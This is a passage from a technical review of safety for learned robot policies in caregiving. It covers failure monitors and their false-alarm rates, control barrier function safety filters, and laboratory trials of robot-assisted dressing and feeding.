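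The accuracy of 0.78 also doesn't show how many false alarms there are, which is a large number. The table below applies FIPER's results to the same 100 spoonfuls, five of which fail. The comparison is only illustrative, since the tests involved ropes and furniture rather than feeding.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Failures caught, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
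| Both signs, level with a conformal guarantee | 3.6 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Both signs, more sensitive level without a guarantee | 4.6 | 33 | 0.30 |
| Either sign, constant level | 4.7 | 54 | 0.20 |

FIPER's best overall result comes from the middle row, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the top row, the guarantee should have limited false alarms to between 1 and 10 per cent of successful runs, depending on the setting, but the monitor flagged 16 per cent on average. This is probably because the tests included altered scenes in which the policy still succeeded, and the guarantee covers only successes under the original conditions. Römer and colleagues also trained the monitor and set its alarm level on the same runs, but the strict version of the guarantee requires separate runs. They had only ten of these runs for each real task, and with ten runs the simple method described above can't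 guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven.

Some monitors, including STAC in its original form, add up their scores from the start of a run. Römer and colleagues found that these monitors recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer, and that their alarms come late. This is a reason to be sceptical of Tytarenko's final scores, which also never decrease during a run. FIPER adds up only the most recent scores. Using a single moment's score instead set off the alarm in most successful runs.

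All of these monitors learn what is normal from runs that somebody labelled a success, so they can't detect harm that was routine in those runs. If the label means that the food reached the mouth, a policy that always presses a little too hard on the lower lip will look normal, because the monitor detects only differences from earlier feedings.

### After the alarm

Studies of monitors usually treat an alarm during a failing run as a good result. For the person in the chair, the result depends on what the robot does next. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of alarms are real, that stopping prevents harm $H$ when the alarm is real, and that it causes harm $h$ when the alarm is false. Stopping is then worthwhile on average if

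$$pH > (1-p)\,h.$$

With the flow monitor at the 30 per cent mark, $p$ is about 0.09, so to justify stopping, the harm prevented has to be at least ten times the harm of a needless stop. That condition is easy to meet while the spoon is still 30 cm from the face, because a needless stop there only wastes time. The delays add up, though. The participants with motor impairments in Park and colleagues' feeding trial took about 41 seconds per mouthful, so a meal of 40 mouthfuls would take 27 minutes. If false alarms interrupted half of all good attempts and each interrupted attempt had to start again, the meal could take up to 55 minutes, and people might reasonably switch the monitor off.

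The Georgia Tech robot responded to every alarm by pausing, then moving the arm back to where the current task had started, keeping the spoon level so that the food didn't spill. In the earlier system that Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) describe in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, a loud, unexpected sound during feeding made the robot withdraw its arm. The user could trigger the same response. In the 2019 version, the whole tablet screen became a stop button while the arm was moving. An accidental press caused the only failed feeding in 100 attempts, and it did no harm. A stop button is a good safeguard for users who can press it in time, but others depend more heavily on the automatic monitor.

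Stopping becomes riskier once the spoon is in the mouth. By default, the 2019 robot placed the tip about 4 cm inside. If the arm freezes there and the woman coughs or has a spasm, her teeth and palate hit a spoon that doesn't move. If the arm withdraws while she is biting down, it pulls on her teeth. The safest response is probably for the arm to give way to her movements, then withdraw slowly once she has let go.

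That is feasible only if the arm is soft enough. The shoulder joint of the Georgia Tech robot had a stiffness of 90 newton-metres per radian. Pushing a spoon held 70 cm from the shoulder 2 cm sideways would take less than 4 newtons, by a rough calculation for that joint alone. This is well below the Mainz median of 15 newtons for pain at the chewing muscle. A stiff industrial arm holding its position would push back far harder. Springs in the PR2 also help keep its arms from dropping quickly if the power fails, so even an emergency cut-off is fairly gentle.

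The right response also depends on the cause of the alarm. If the user is biting the spoon, the arm should yield, but if the arm has hit the table, it should back away. If the software has frozen, the arm may be unable to do either. A monitor that identified the cause could choose between these responses, but the 54 per cent accuracy at Henry Evans's home is too low to rely on. Engineers therefore need, for each stage of the task, a default response that does little harm whatever the cause. The suggestions below follow from the mechanics of each situation, not from trials.

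| When the alarm comes | What freezing would do | A better default |
|---|---|---|
| The spoon is in free air | Delay the meal | Hold still or back away |
| The spoon is between the teeth | Leave a hard object in the mouth during a cough or bite | Yield, then withdraw slowly |
| A sleeve is tight around a bent elbow | Keep pulling on the arm | Slacken the fabric, then stop |
| A person is halfway between bed and chair | Leave the body's full weight on a few areas of skin | Lower the person to the nearest support |

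Lifting is the hardest case. Cutting the power could drop the person, and holding still strains motors that may already be near their limit. Reversing the movement may not work because the person may have slid in the robot's arms. An alarm during a lift therefore has to trigger another movement, which can also fail.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by choosing when the monitor is most sensitive. Before the robot takes any of the person's weight, a false alarm only means that the robot has to place its hands again, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. Once the person has left the bed, the monitor should require much stronger evidence before raising an alarm, unless the robot has a recovery controller that can set the person down safely. FIPER and the Georgia Tech monitors already vary their alarm thresholds during a run, but they do so based on how the scores normally change.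 In caregiving, the thresholds should also reflect how a stop would affect the person at that moment.

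## Safety filters: what is proved and what trials found

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and can change each command before the robot carries it out. The arm may then continue more slowly or in a slightly different direction, whereas a monitor can only raise an alarm or stop the arm. Some filters come with a mathematical proof that the robot will stay within set limits. The proof depends on assumptions about the camera, the arm and the person, and all of these assumptions are less likely to hold in care work.

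### From a minimum distance to a speed limit

Suppose that a robot is cutting vegetables beside the woman in the wheelchair. Wu and colleagues, in their caregiving system E²-CARE, require at least 10 cm between robot and person in this situation. If $x$ is the state of robot and person and $d(x)$ the distance between them, the requirement becomes a function:

$$h(x) = d(x) - d_{\min}.$$

It is positive when the robot is far enough away and negative when it is too close. A filter that acted only when $h$ reached zero would let the knife arrive at the limit at full speed. A control barrier function therefore restricts how fast $h$ may fall:

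$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The nearer the knife gets, the more slowly it may approach. Under this condition $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which shrinks towards zero without crossing it.

At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

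The result $u^\star$ is the permitted command closest to the policy's own. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

When a knife is 14 cm from the woman's hand, $h$ is 4 cm. If $\gamma$ is 2 per second, the knife may approach at no more than 8 cm per second. If the policy commands 20 cm per second towards her and 5 cm per second sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 8 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the distance is about 13.2 cm and the limit has dropped to 6.4 cm per second.

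This works if her hand stays still, but suppose it moves towards the knife at 10 cm per second. A filter that uses her hand's speed makes the knife back away at 2 cm per second, while one that uses only its latest position doesn't start to retreat until her hand is inside the 10 cm limit. The distance then settles at 5 cm, where the knife retreats as fast as her hand approaches. If her hand moved at 20 cm per second, the distance would shrink towards zero. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives general conditions under which a robot subject to a disturbance stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, though the size of that relaxation matters a great deal when the robot is holding a knife.

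### What the proof covers

Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) state the theorem in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*. It guarantees that $h$ stays at or above zero for as long as the motion remains within the model, under three conditions. The robot must start with $h \ge 0$, some command within the motors' limits must satisfy the rate condition in every state the model covers, and the filter's commands must vary smoothly enough with the state. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, the rate condition is also necessary when the safe set is closed and bounded, so the method restricts the robot no more than necessary.

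The theorem is about a model, and a meal can depart from the model in several ways.

| What the proof assumes | How a meal could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| The filter knows where the person is | The camera places her chin 3 cm too far back |
| The arm moves as the model predicts | A full cup makes the arm sag |
| Some command satisfies every limit | Her face is on one side of the arm and a guest's hand on the other |
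| The person moves no faster than a stated bound | She has a spasm |
| The filter acts continuously | The controller updates at intervals |

Engineers can relax some of these assumptions. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds measurement uncertainty into the condition and demonstrates the method on a simulated Segway. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) ranks conflicting limits so that lower-ranked ones give way and a solution still exists, and tests this on a real robot. But somebody has to choose the ranking, and when the robot is near a person, that can mean choosing which of two harms to risk.

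*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter for robots controlled by the VLA π0.5. It protects an object that the robot does not need to touch, such as a glass beside the dish it is fetching. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five egg-shaped volumes and keeps them away from a sixth around the object, which a camera tracks. Agarwal acknowledges that little of the filter's safety proof holds in a working system. In simulation, the robot disturbed the object in 65.6 per cent of runs without the filter and 27.3 per cent with it. On a real arm, it touched the object in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it.

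Better cameras would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one condition, where the object moved 30 cm away, the filter reduced collisions from 46.0 to 22.4 per cent. Giving it the object's exact shape and position reduced them only to 18.4 per cent. The filter also approximates how the arm's joints will move, leaves the elbow unguarded and has no term for the object's speed. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for moving objects. When no command satisfies all the limits, the filter carries out the policy's original command, which may be tolerable around a glass but is a terrible default near a face.

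### Limits written by a language model

Some limits, such as a minimum distance, can be the same in every kitchen, but others depend on what people are doing. E²-CARE is designed to set these other limits automatically. It first builds a map of the home that records people, objects and parts of the robot, and how they relate to each other. A planner then chooses a sequence of skills, such as picking up food and bringing it to the mouth, and the system attaches limits to each skill.

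Engineers write the hard constraints in advance, covering joint range, collisions and the minimum distance from people. A language model generates the soft constraints from the task, the map and the user's stated preferences. For example, if the user is eating in front of the television, the soft constraints may be to move slowly and stay out of the space between the user's face and the screen.

The filter treats the two kinds differently:

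$$\min_{u,\;s_i\ge 0}\; \|u-u_{\text{skill}}\|^2 + \sum_i s_i^2$$

$$\dot h_i^{\text{soft}} \ge -\alpha(h_i^{\text{soft}}) - s_i, \qquad \dot h_j^{\text{hard}} \ge -\alpha(h_j^{\text{hard}}).$$

The function $\alpha$ has the same role as $\gamma h$ above. Each slack variable $s_i$ lets the filter violate a soft constraint for a penalty, so the arm may briefly block the television if it would otherwise hit someone. Hard constraints have no slack variables. A further condition limits how far the filter may depart from the original command. This keeps the skill recognisable, but could leave the filter without a solution when someone suddenly leans in.

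Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with assistive equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. Three people had labelled the constraints each scene required. Given a perfect map, the system found 89 to 95 per cent of these, depending on the task, and 86 to 91 per cent of the constraints it wrote were valid. A safety filter could not enforce the 5 to 11 per cent that the system missed.

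The next table gives the share of time steps in which a simulated Kinova arm satisfied every constraint. The last column is for a barrier filter with a fixed set of limits.

| Scene | E²-CARE | E²-CARE with perfect perception | Same skills, no constraints | Fixed limits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, user watching television | 96.1% | 100% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Feeding at a shared meal | 90.0% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
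| Cooking near the care recipient | 92.0% | 100% | 45.8% | 69.2% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 30.7% | 45.8% |
| Bathing on a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 33.6% | 54.6% |
| Bathing in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Combing, user watching television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 38.4% | 59.8% |
| Combing, user talking to a carer | 85.3% | 95.7% | 33.3% | 47.3% |

The system beats the alternatives in every scene, but does worst at bathing, where the robot works closest to the skin and over the largest area. The paper's text gives a range of 82.8 to 96.1 per cent, but this excludes both bathing scenes. The text also gives the average gap between these results and those with perfect perception as under 6 points, but the figures in the table average about 7.

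The measure combines hard and soft constraints, so a score of 65.9 per cent does not necessarily mean that the robot was dangerously close to someone for the remaining third of a bed bath. It may instead have been holding a wet sponge above an electrical device, which the constraints are also meant to prevent. Perfect perception raises the figure only to 73.5 per cent, so the rest of the shortfall must have other causes, perhaps constraints that conflict in a cramped space or that the language model left out. Two arms with a more restricted range of movement did worse, satisfying all constraints only about 55 per cent of the time.

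### Ten minutes with a student, years with a patient

Wu and colleagues also ran a user study of feeding and meal preparation on two real arms, with five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. Participants rated perceived safety, appropriateness and satisfaction on seven-point scales. At shared meals, the full system scored significantly higher than the same skills without constraints, with the largest difference in appropriateness. In the cooking scenario, the robot used a version of π0.5 trained on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling. It turned the blade away when someone approached. Ratings were also high in this scenario, but for safety reasons participants did not try the version without constraints, so these ratings have no baseline for comparison.

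The study is good evidence that healthy young adults notice and like the adaptation. It provides little evidence about injury, because people can feel safe beside an unsafe robot that hasn't failed yet. None of the participants were in the age group that most often needs such help, and the robot fed them using hand-designed skills, so the study didn't test a neural feeding policy.

The soft constraints can also become outdated during a skill, because the language model takes about two seconds and runs only once per skill. The filter itself needs about 0.15 milliseconds, and a person detector updates roughly every 4 milliseconds. If a guest sits down halfway through a spoonful, the distance limit can apply to the guest almost at once, while the soft constraints are still based on the earlier scene. The formula for $\dot h$ also includes only the robot's movement, so the filter reacts to where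 a person is and falls behind someone who keeps moving.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the controller and that "end-to-end safety is conditional on perception accuracy". If the detector misses a hand under a blanket, the filter will not protect the hand.

### When the robot has to touch the person

A filter that enforces $d \ge 10$ cm would also keep a spoon out of the woman's mouth. Removing the limit for the last 10 cm would remove the protection where she needs it, so the filter has to limit something other than distance. When E²-CARE delivers a bite, it switches to a yielding controller that regulates force and stops the arm if the force exceeds a set threshold. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), a method for dressing, also limits force.

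Zanella and colleagues limit the energy with which the arm approaches:

$$h = \bar K - \tfrac12\, m\, v_+^2.$$

Here $\bar K$ is the energy budget, $m$ is the arm's effective mass in the direction of the expected contact, and $v_+$ is its speed in that direction, counted as zero when the arm moves away. In the spring model from the section on injury, the force limit for a clamped face gives a budget of $65^2/(2\times 75{,}000)$, or 0.028 joules. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg, this sets the same limit of 10 cm per second as before, but the filter still lets the arm move fast in harmless directions. In one reaching test, the arm peaked at 0.56 metres per second with this filter, and at 0.14 with a filter that applied the same budget to all of the arm's motion.

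They then let the arm run into a soft object, once without the filter and once with it. The peak force fell from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but in both trials the arm went on pressing with about 9 newtons. The filter limits kinetic energy, and a stationary arm has none, however hard it pushes. This is a serious gap for a washing robot, which spends most of its time in steady contact.

Leaving retreat unlimited is suitable for a handover, where a robot should always be free to withdraw, but less suitable when a spoon is in someone's mouth. If the person bites down and the arm pulls back, the motion counts as retreat, so the filter doesn't limit it. An engineer could add a second limit for withdrawal, but would first have to anticipate this case.

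### Braking without leaving the path

A filter can protect the person but cause the task to fail. When it pushes an arm sideways to avoid a hand, the policy's next camera image may be unlike anything in its demonstrations, and its errors may compound. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in diffusion policies on three simulated tasks, with a moving object nearby and contact forbidden. A barrier filter reduced average success to 4 per cent, while PACS, the filter proposed in the paper, reached 69 per cent.

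PACS changes the arm's speed but never its path. It turns each action chunk into a planned path and calculates everywhere the person could reach, assuming a maximum human speed. Before each small step, it checks whether the robot could still brake to a safe state along that path. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last braking plan that passed. The policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm did not put them in an unfamiliar situation.

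When a real arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, it succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier filter. The designers of PACS set up that comparison. Agarwal's results are less bleak, with π0.5 achieving an overall success rate of 61.4 per cent with a barrier filter and 62.9 per cent without one. But on stationary hazards, a version of that filter raised the share of runs that avoided the object but failed the task from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. The filter seems to have made some runs fail that would have succeeded, and let others succeed by preventing a collision.

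The feeding test comes closest to care. A diffusion policy trained on 50 demonstrations had to move a fork into a mouth and out again, and it succeeded in 63 per cent of 30 runs, with or without the PACS filter. The robot broke the safety rule in 85 per cent of time steps without the filter and in none with it. A breach means that the arm carried too much energy when it could have touched the person, whether or not it did. The limit was 0.001 joules, chosen to protect the eye. An arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg would have to slow to about 2 cm per second to meet it.

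The mouth, however, was a hole in a printed picture of a face. Turning, coughing or biting would test the assumed speed limit, but a printed face does none of these. Römer and colleagues also fed a real person, but report only that the arm slowed down and moved carefully. PACS also relies on braking, which doesn't protect a person during a lift.

### Steering a policy back to what it can recognise

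The same problem suggests a different use for a filter, which is to keep the policy in situations that it can handle. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define a region of arm positions from which the policy's camera can see its target and its vision network can recognise the view. They generate thousands of positions near the demonstrated ones and render what the camera would see from each. Two scores between 0 and 1 then make up the barrier function:

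$$h(x) = \text{visibility}(x)\times\text{recognisability}(x).$$

Visibility falls as the target nears the edge of the image, and recognisability falls as the network's response to the view differs more from its responses during the demonstrations. When the arm is about to leave the region, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to the command that should keep the arm inside.

The trials used two diffusion policies. A simulated arm lifted an object, and a real arm in the laboratory put a sweet into a bin. The disturbed runs combined new starting positions, pushes during the task and unfamiliar objects in view.

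| Policy and task | Normal, without recovery | Normal, with recovery | Disturbed, without recovery | Disturbed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossway Diffusion, simulated | 92% | 100% | 48% | 90% |
| Diffusion Policy, simulated | 68% | 99% | 35% | 89% |
| Crossway Diffusion, real arm | 60% | 87% | 42% | 84% |
| Diffusion Policy, real arm | 70% | 85% | 45% | 83% |

These are large gains without any retraining, and they fit the theory that a policy's errors grow once it reaches unfamiliar states. The "execution guarantee" that Ahmed, Akash and Begum claim is weaker than it sounds, because their mathematics can show only that a controller is able to keep the arm inside the region. It can't show that the policy will finish the task from there, and about one run in seven on the real arm still failed. The printed recovery condition also has the opposite sign from the usual one, so it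 limits how fast $h$ may rise. This is presumably a slip, but anyone copying the formula should check it.

Most importantly, "safe" here means that the task is likely to succeed. The region contains no information about where a person's body is, and the method assumes that nothing new blocks the view of the target. Moving targets, such as a mouth, remain an open problem. In a feeding robot, recovery control would need a separate filter around it to stop the arm from taking a shortcut past the woman's eye.

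### Guessing what the person will do

Designers must choose the maximum speed at which they assume a person can move, and a higher speed requires a larger safety margin. If an arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a head that moves at up to 10 cm per second requires a margin of 2 cm. At one metre per second, the margin is 20 cm, and feeding becomes very slow.

Reachability analysis treats this as a game between robot and person. Let $g(x)$ be positive in a collision and $l(x)$ be zero or less once the robot has reached its goal. The value of a state is

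$$V(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\},$$

where the robot picks its movement $u_R$ to lower the value, the person picks $u_H$ to raise it, and $x^+$ is the state that follows. If $V(x)\le 0$, the robot can reach its goal without a collision whatever the person does. Since few people try to collide with a robot, planning for the worst case makes the robot needlessly timid.

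*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that narrows the game by limiting the person in it to likely responses. A neural network predicts how the person is likely to respond to the robot's plan. In the tests, a simulated robot arm and a simulated human arm reached for mugs and bottles on a table. If both arms went for the same kind of object, the human arm normally switched to a different kind. Each row below covers 1,000 trials.

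| What the robot plans for | How the person behaves | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Gives way | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| The worst case | Gives way | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Likely responses (SLIDE) | Gives way | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| Likely responses (SLIDE) | Never changes target | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| Likely responses (SLIDE) | Heads for the robot's target | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE coped with a person who ignored the robot, although its prediction network had not been trained on such people. Collisions doubled when the person did the opposite of what the network predicted. Pandya and colleagues call this person adversarial, but in feeding the same behaviour is ordinary cooperation, because the diner leans towards the spot where the spoon is going. A prediction model trained on people who keep out of the robot's way would mispredict the diner's movement at every bite.

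The robot in the second row plans for the worst case, so it should never collide from a state that the analysis marks as safe, yet it collided 14 times. The game was too large to solve exactly, so the team trained networks to approximate the solution, and the proof does not cover the approximation. They suggest checking the result after training.

### Limits that fit in an equation

Despite these gaps, a filter has the same practical advantage as a force limiter. It works with any policy, however opaque, because it needs only the policy's commands. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023), a draft by a roboticist and a law scholar, proposes using such tools to certify robots whose networks nobody can explain.

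A safety filter must locate the person it protects, and usually another neural network does that. Safety then depends on a perception network that is also opaque, and an error there can disable the protection unnoticed. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the VLA's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of an image influence it. This could save computation, but if the policy misses a hand, the filter might miss it too, so independent sensors are a better choice near people.

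A filter can also check the request instead of the movement. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong and Bajcsy (2024) train a network to predict whether a policy can safely carry out a requested goal. If it can't, the robot proposes the most similar goal it can manage, such as the brown bowl when it would drop the red one. So far this works in simulation. In care, the user would still decide whether to accept the offer or call a carer.

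Strawn and Sokol's worked example defines safety as a low chance of collision, the kind of harm that filters handle well. E²-CARE's language model can generate limits on distance, region, orientation and velocity that must hold throughout a skill. Wu and colleagues leave rules about the order of events, such as "Don't offer the next spoonful until she has swallowed", to future work.

Other harms cannot be measured. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, counts perceived safety and ethical sensing as part of safety around people. It cites a bathing robot whose designers, for ethical reasons, restricted its vision to lidar, which measures distances with laser light. That choice respects a naked person's privacy but may give a safety filter less information, and no barrier function can determine how much information to give up for privacy.

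A filter also can't account for the harm of doing nothing. An arm that stops 10 cm from the woman's mouth and stays there satisfies every limit on distance, speed and force. This can happen even when the software has no fault. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) finds that the optimisation itself can create resting points that trap the robot. A feeding robot therefore also needs a timer that calls someone to help if the arm stays still too long.

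## Laboratory trials with people: dressing, feeding and bathing

Researchers have tested learned policies on more people for dressing than for feeding or bathing. In four studies published between 2023 and 2026, robots controlled by neural networks pulled sleeves onto the arms of 48 volunteers. Robots have also fed people, but engineers programmed most of the movements by hand, and a 2026 bathing study tested its robot only on a mannequin. Few of the participants in these trials resembled the people who need this help.

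### From simulated cloth to a real sleeve

A policy that learns dressing by trial and error trains first on simulated cloth. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had a simulated robot pull five garments onto bodies of various sizes, in 6,750 combinations of body, arm pose and garment. The policy received a point cloud, a set of points that a depth camera measures on the surfaces in front of it, with each point labelled as arm, garment or gripper. The reward grew with the length of arm inside the sleeve, and progress along the upper arm counted five times as much as progress along the forearm. This weighting encouraged the policy to turn at the elbow.

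A single network learned poorly when it trained on every arm pose at once, so Wang and colleagues divided the poses into 27 ranges, trained a policy for each, and then trained one network to imitate all 27. Because real cloth looks different to a camera from simulated cloth, they gave this network point clouds with pieces of the garment missing, shrunken or enlarged. The 27 teacher policies worked from clean point clouds, so the network learned to make the right movement even when its own input was flawed.

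The sleeve also hides the arm from the camera, a more basic problem that damaged data can't solve. It covers the hand first, then the forearm, then the elbow, where it is most likely to catch. Wang and colleagues measured the arm before the sleeve covered it and used that measurement throughout the run, which works only if the person doesn't move.

The policy succeeded in all 50 runs on a manikin, where success meant covering a mark four-fifths of the way up the upper arm. It succeeded in 57 per cent of 425 runs with 17 volunteers aged 19 to 29, although it covered 86 per cent of the arm on average. The manikin held one pose and the volunteers held five, so harder poses explain part of the drop. Even so, the manikin runs were a poor guide to how the policy would perform with people. Most of the volunteers had sore arms after 30 runs, and someone with weak shoulders may not be able to hold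 an arm still for a single run.

### Learning how hard the sleeve will pull

Simulators are worse at cloth forces than at the look of cloth. Simulated garments often stretch more and slide more easily than real ones, so a policy can learn to pull in a way that snags a real sleeve. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* kept the simulation-trained policy as it was and added a second network, trained only on real measurements. From the point cloud $o$, the last five force readings $F$ and a proposed movement $a$, this network predicts the force that the person will feel at the next step. The robot then carries out

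$$a^\star=\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(o,F,a)\le\tau,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's preference for each movement, $d$ the predicted force and $\tau$ a limit of 5.4 newtons. In practice, the program samples a set of candidate movements, discards those with too high a predicted force, and picks the policy's favourite among the rest. If the top candidate would pull with 7 newtons and the runner-up with 4, the robot makes the runner-up's movement.

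This resembles a safety filter, but it uses a learned prediction instead of an equation, so it has no proof of safety. In 4 per cent of time steps, the predicted force exceeded the limit for every candidate movement. The robot then made the movement with the lowest predicted force instead of stopping.

The researchers trained the force network on 264 runs with 11 people. They then tested three methods, with 80 runs each, on ten other people aged 19 to 36, who held their arms still. With the force limit, the robot covered 81 per cent of the arm, compared with 71 per cent for the same policy without it. The average excess over 5.4 newtons was 0.09 newtons with the limit and between 0.3 and 0.4 newtons with the two comparison methods. Limiting the force improved coverage because a high force usually meant that the sleeve had caught, so avoiding high forces also avoided snags.

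The force network's error was more than seven times larger on new people than on those in its training data, though still under 0.05 newtons. The researchers acknowledge that their volunteers were younger than likely users. They expect the method to work for older people if it trains on data from them, which is plausible but hasn't been shown. Another limitation is that the sensor measures the total pull at the robot's wrist, not the pressure under a tight seam.

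### Dressing an arm that moves

A robot that relies on an old measurement of the arm can't adjust when the person moves it, for example to scratch an itch. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their policy only the part of the arm still visible to the camera, and used force to make up for what the cloth hid. The robot can detect a small change in the elbow's angle as a tug, even if the sleeve hides it from the camera.

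Their simulator became unstable when cloth touched a moving arm, so the policy first learned on still ones. For a policy trained this way, every real movement is out-of-distribution. The team let it dress eight volunteers who moved their arms, recorded 192 runs, many of them imperfect, and retrained it on the recordings with offline reinforcement learning. During this retraining, the force reading $f$ adjusted the network's visual features $V$:

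$$V' = \gamma(f)\,V+\beta(f).$$

The learned functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ strengthen, weaken or shift each feature, so the same view can lead to a different movement when the sleeve is pulling hard. The reward combined an estimate of progress with a penalty for force, $-\min(1,\|f\|/8)^2$, with $f$ in newtons. The penalty stops growing at 8 newtons, so a pull of 17 newtons incurred the same penalty as a pull of 8. Of the recorded forces, 95 per cent stayed below 8 newtons, and a separate rule ended any run in which the force rose above 18.

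Hao and colleagues tested the new policy on 12 people aged 21 to 39, using it in 168 of 264 runs. The two test garments had long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch, and neither was in the training data. The volunteers waved, used a phone, rubbed their noses or improvised. On average, the policy pulled the sleeve over 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm. On an upper arm of 30 cm, that leaves the sleeve about 8 cm short of the shoulder, so a carer would often have to pull it up the rest of the way.

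Average coverage was lowest, at 60 per cent, when volunteers lowered their arms. This weakness would matter every day, because people lower their arms when they are tired. The garment hid almost the whole lowered arm, and some people pulled the sleeve and the robot's gripper down with a force that may have been rare in the training recordings, which used looser or stretchier garments. In one such run, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. In another failure, a volunteer scratching their head stretched the cloth over the elbow, and the policy turned the gripper inward while the sleeve was still on the forearm. The gripper then moved sideways in front of the volunteer's body and made no more progress.

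Speed is a further limit. The policy updated about once a second, which is too slow to respond to a spasm, and the script for the recording sessions called for slower movements than people would naturally make.

### Where the 89 per cent comes from

Sun and colleagues trained their real robot on the 210 demonstrations with still arms, using no simulated cloth. Their fast correction tracks a patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve's edge. It treats the patch as rigid and shifts the gripper's next positions by as much as the patch moves, up to a cap that prevents jerks.

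They report a success rate of 89 per cent, with a margin of 10.4 points, "over all 252 trials". But those trials, with nine volunteers, were split between seven methods, so each method had only 36. The reported figures fit 36 trials well, since 32 successes out of 36 is 88.9 per cent and the usual 95 per cent margin is then 10.4 points, whereas 252 trials would give a margin of about 4. Success also appears to mean getting the sleeve onto the arm, which happened before the volunteers began moving their arms. The average coverage of 88 per cent is better evidence about moving arms because it includes the part of the trial in which they moved.

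The next table shows coverage with and without the fast correction.

| Garment or movement | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vest | 92% | 93% |
| Shirt | 89% | 92% |
| Windbreaker | 83% | 50% |
| Up and down, side to side, back and forth, waving (each) | 100% | 83% |
| Using a phone | 77% | 76% |
| Receiving an object | 50% | 60% |

The correction helped most with the windbreaker and with simple swings. It made no difference when people were using a phone, and coverage was slightly lower with it when they reached for an object. Each movement had only six runs per method, so the difference between 50 and 60 per cent could easily be chance, but leaving half the arm bare when someone reaches for a cup is a poor result either way.

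Runs ended when the garment touched the body in the wrong way or the robot stalled for more than five seconds. Sun and colleagues explain that movement before the sleeve is on can misalign it with the hand, and that the limit on the robot's corrections makes it lag behind fast or large movements. In another 150 runs, performance dropped when the arm swung 80 to 100 cm nearly once a second. This test didn't cover Parkinsonian tremor, which is much smaller but several times faster.

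The trial provides almost no evidence about force. The policy has no force input, and the robot's limit on tool force was 120 newtons, about seven times the force at which Hao and colleagues stopped a run. The robot's limit is below the 150 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 permits on a clamped upper arm, but the ISO limits are for factory workers.

All four systems start with the garment already in the gripper and dress one arm. The second sleeve of a coat is harder, because the first sleeve now holds the coat against the body. *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) addresses this with a controller that simulates the coat in real time to work out where the hidden cloth must be, then chooses the movements of two robot arms to bring each sleeve to its shoulder. The controller has no learned movement policy, and an engineer can inspect every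 quantity it uses. But someone has to supply the coat's mass, stiffness and friction and the user's body size.

### Feeding robots that learn what to do but not how to move

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete of the recent feeding systems, which feeds, gives drinks through a straw and holds a cloth for wiping the mouth. Neural networks identify the food, locate the head and choose which food-handling skill to use, but engineers wrote the skills, including the approach to the mouth. The language model that personalises the robot can add only three kinds of step to the behaviour tree (pause, wait for a gesture, retract) and can change settings such as speed only within ranges the team judged safe.

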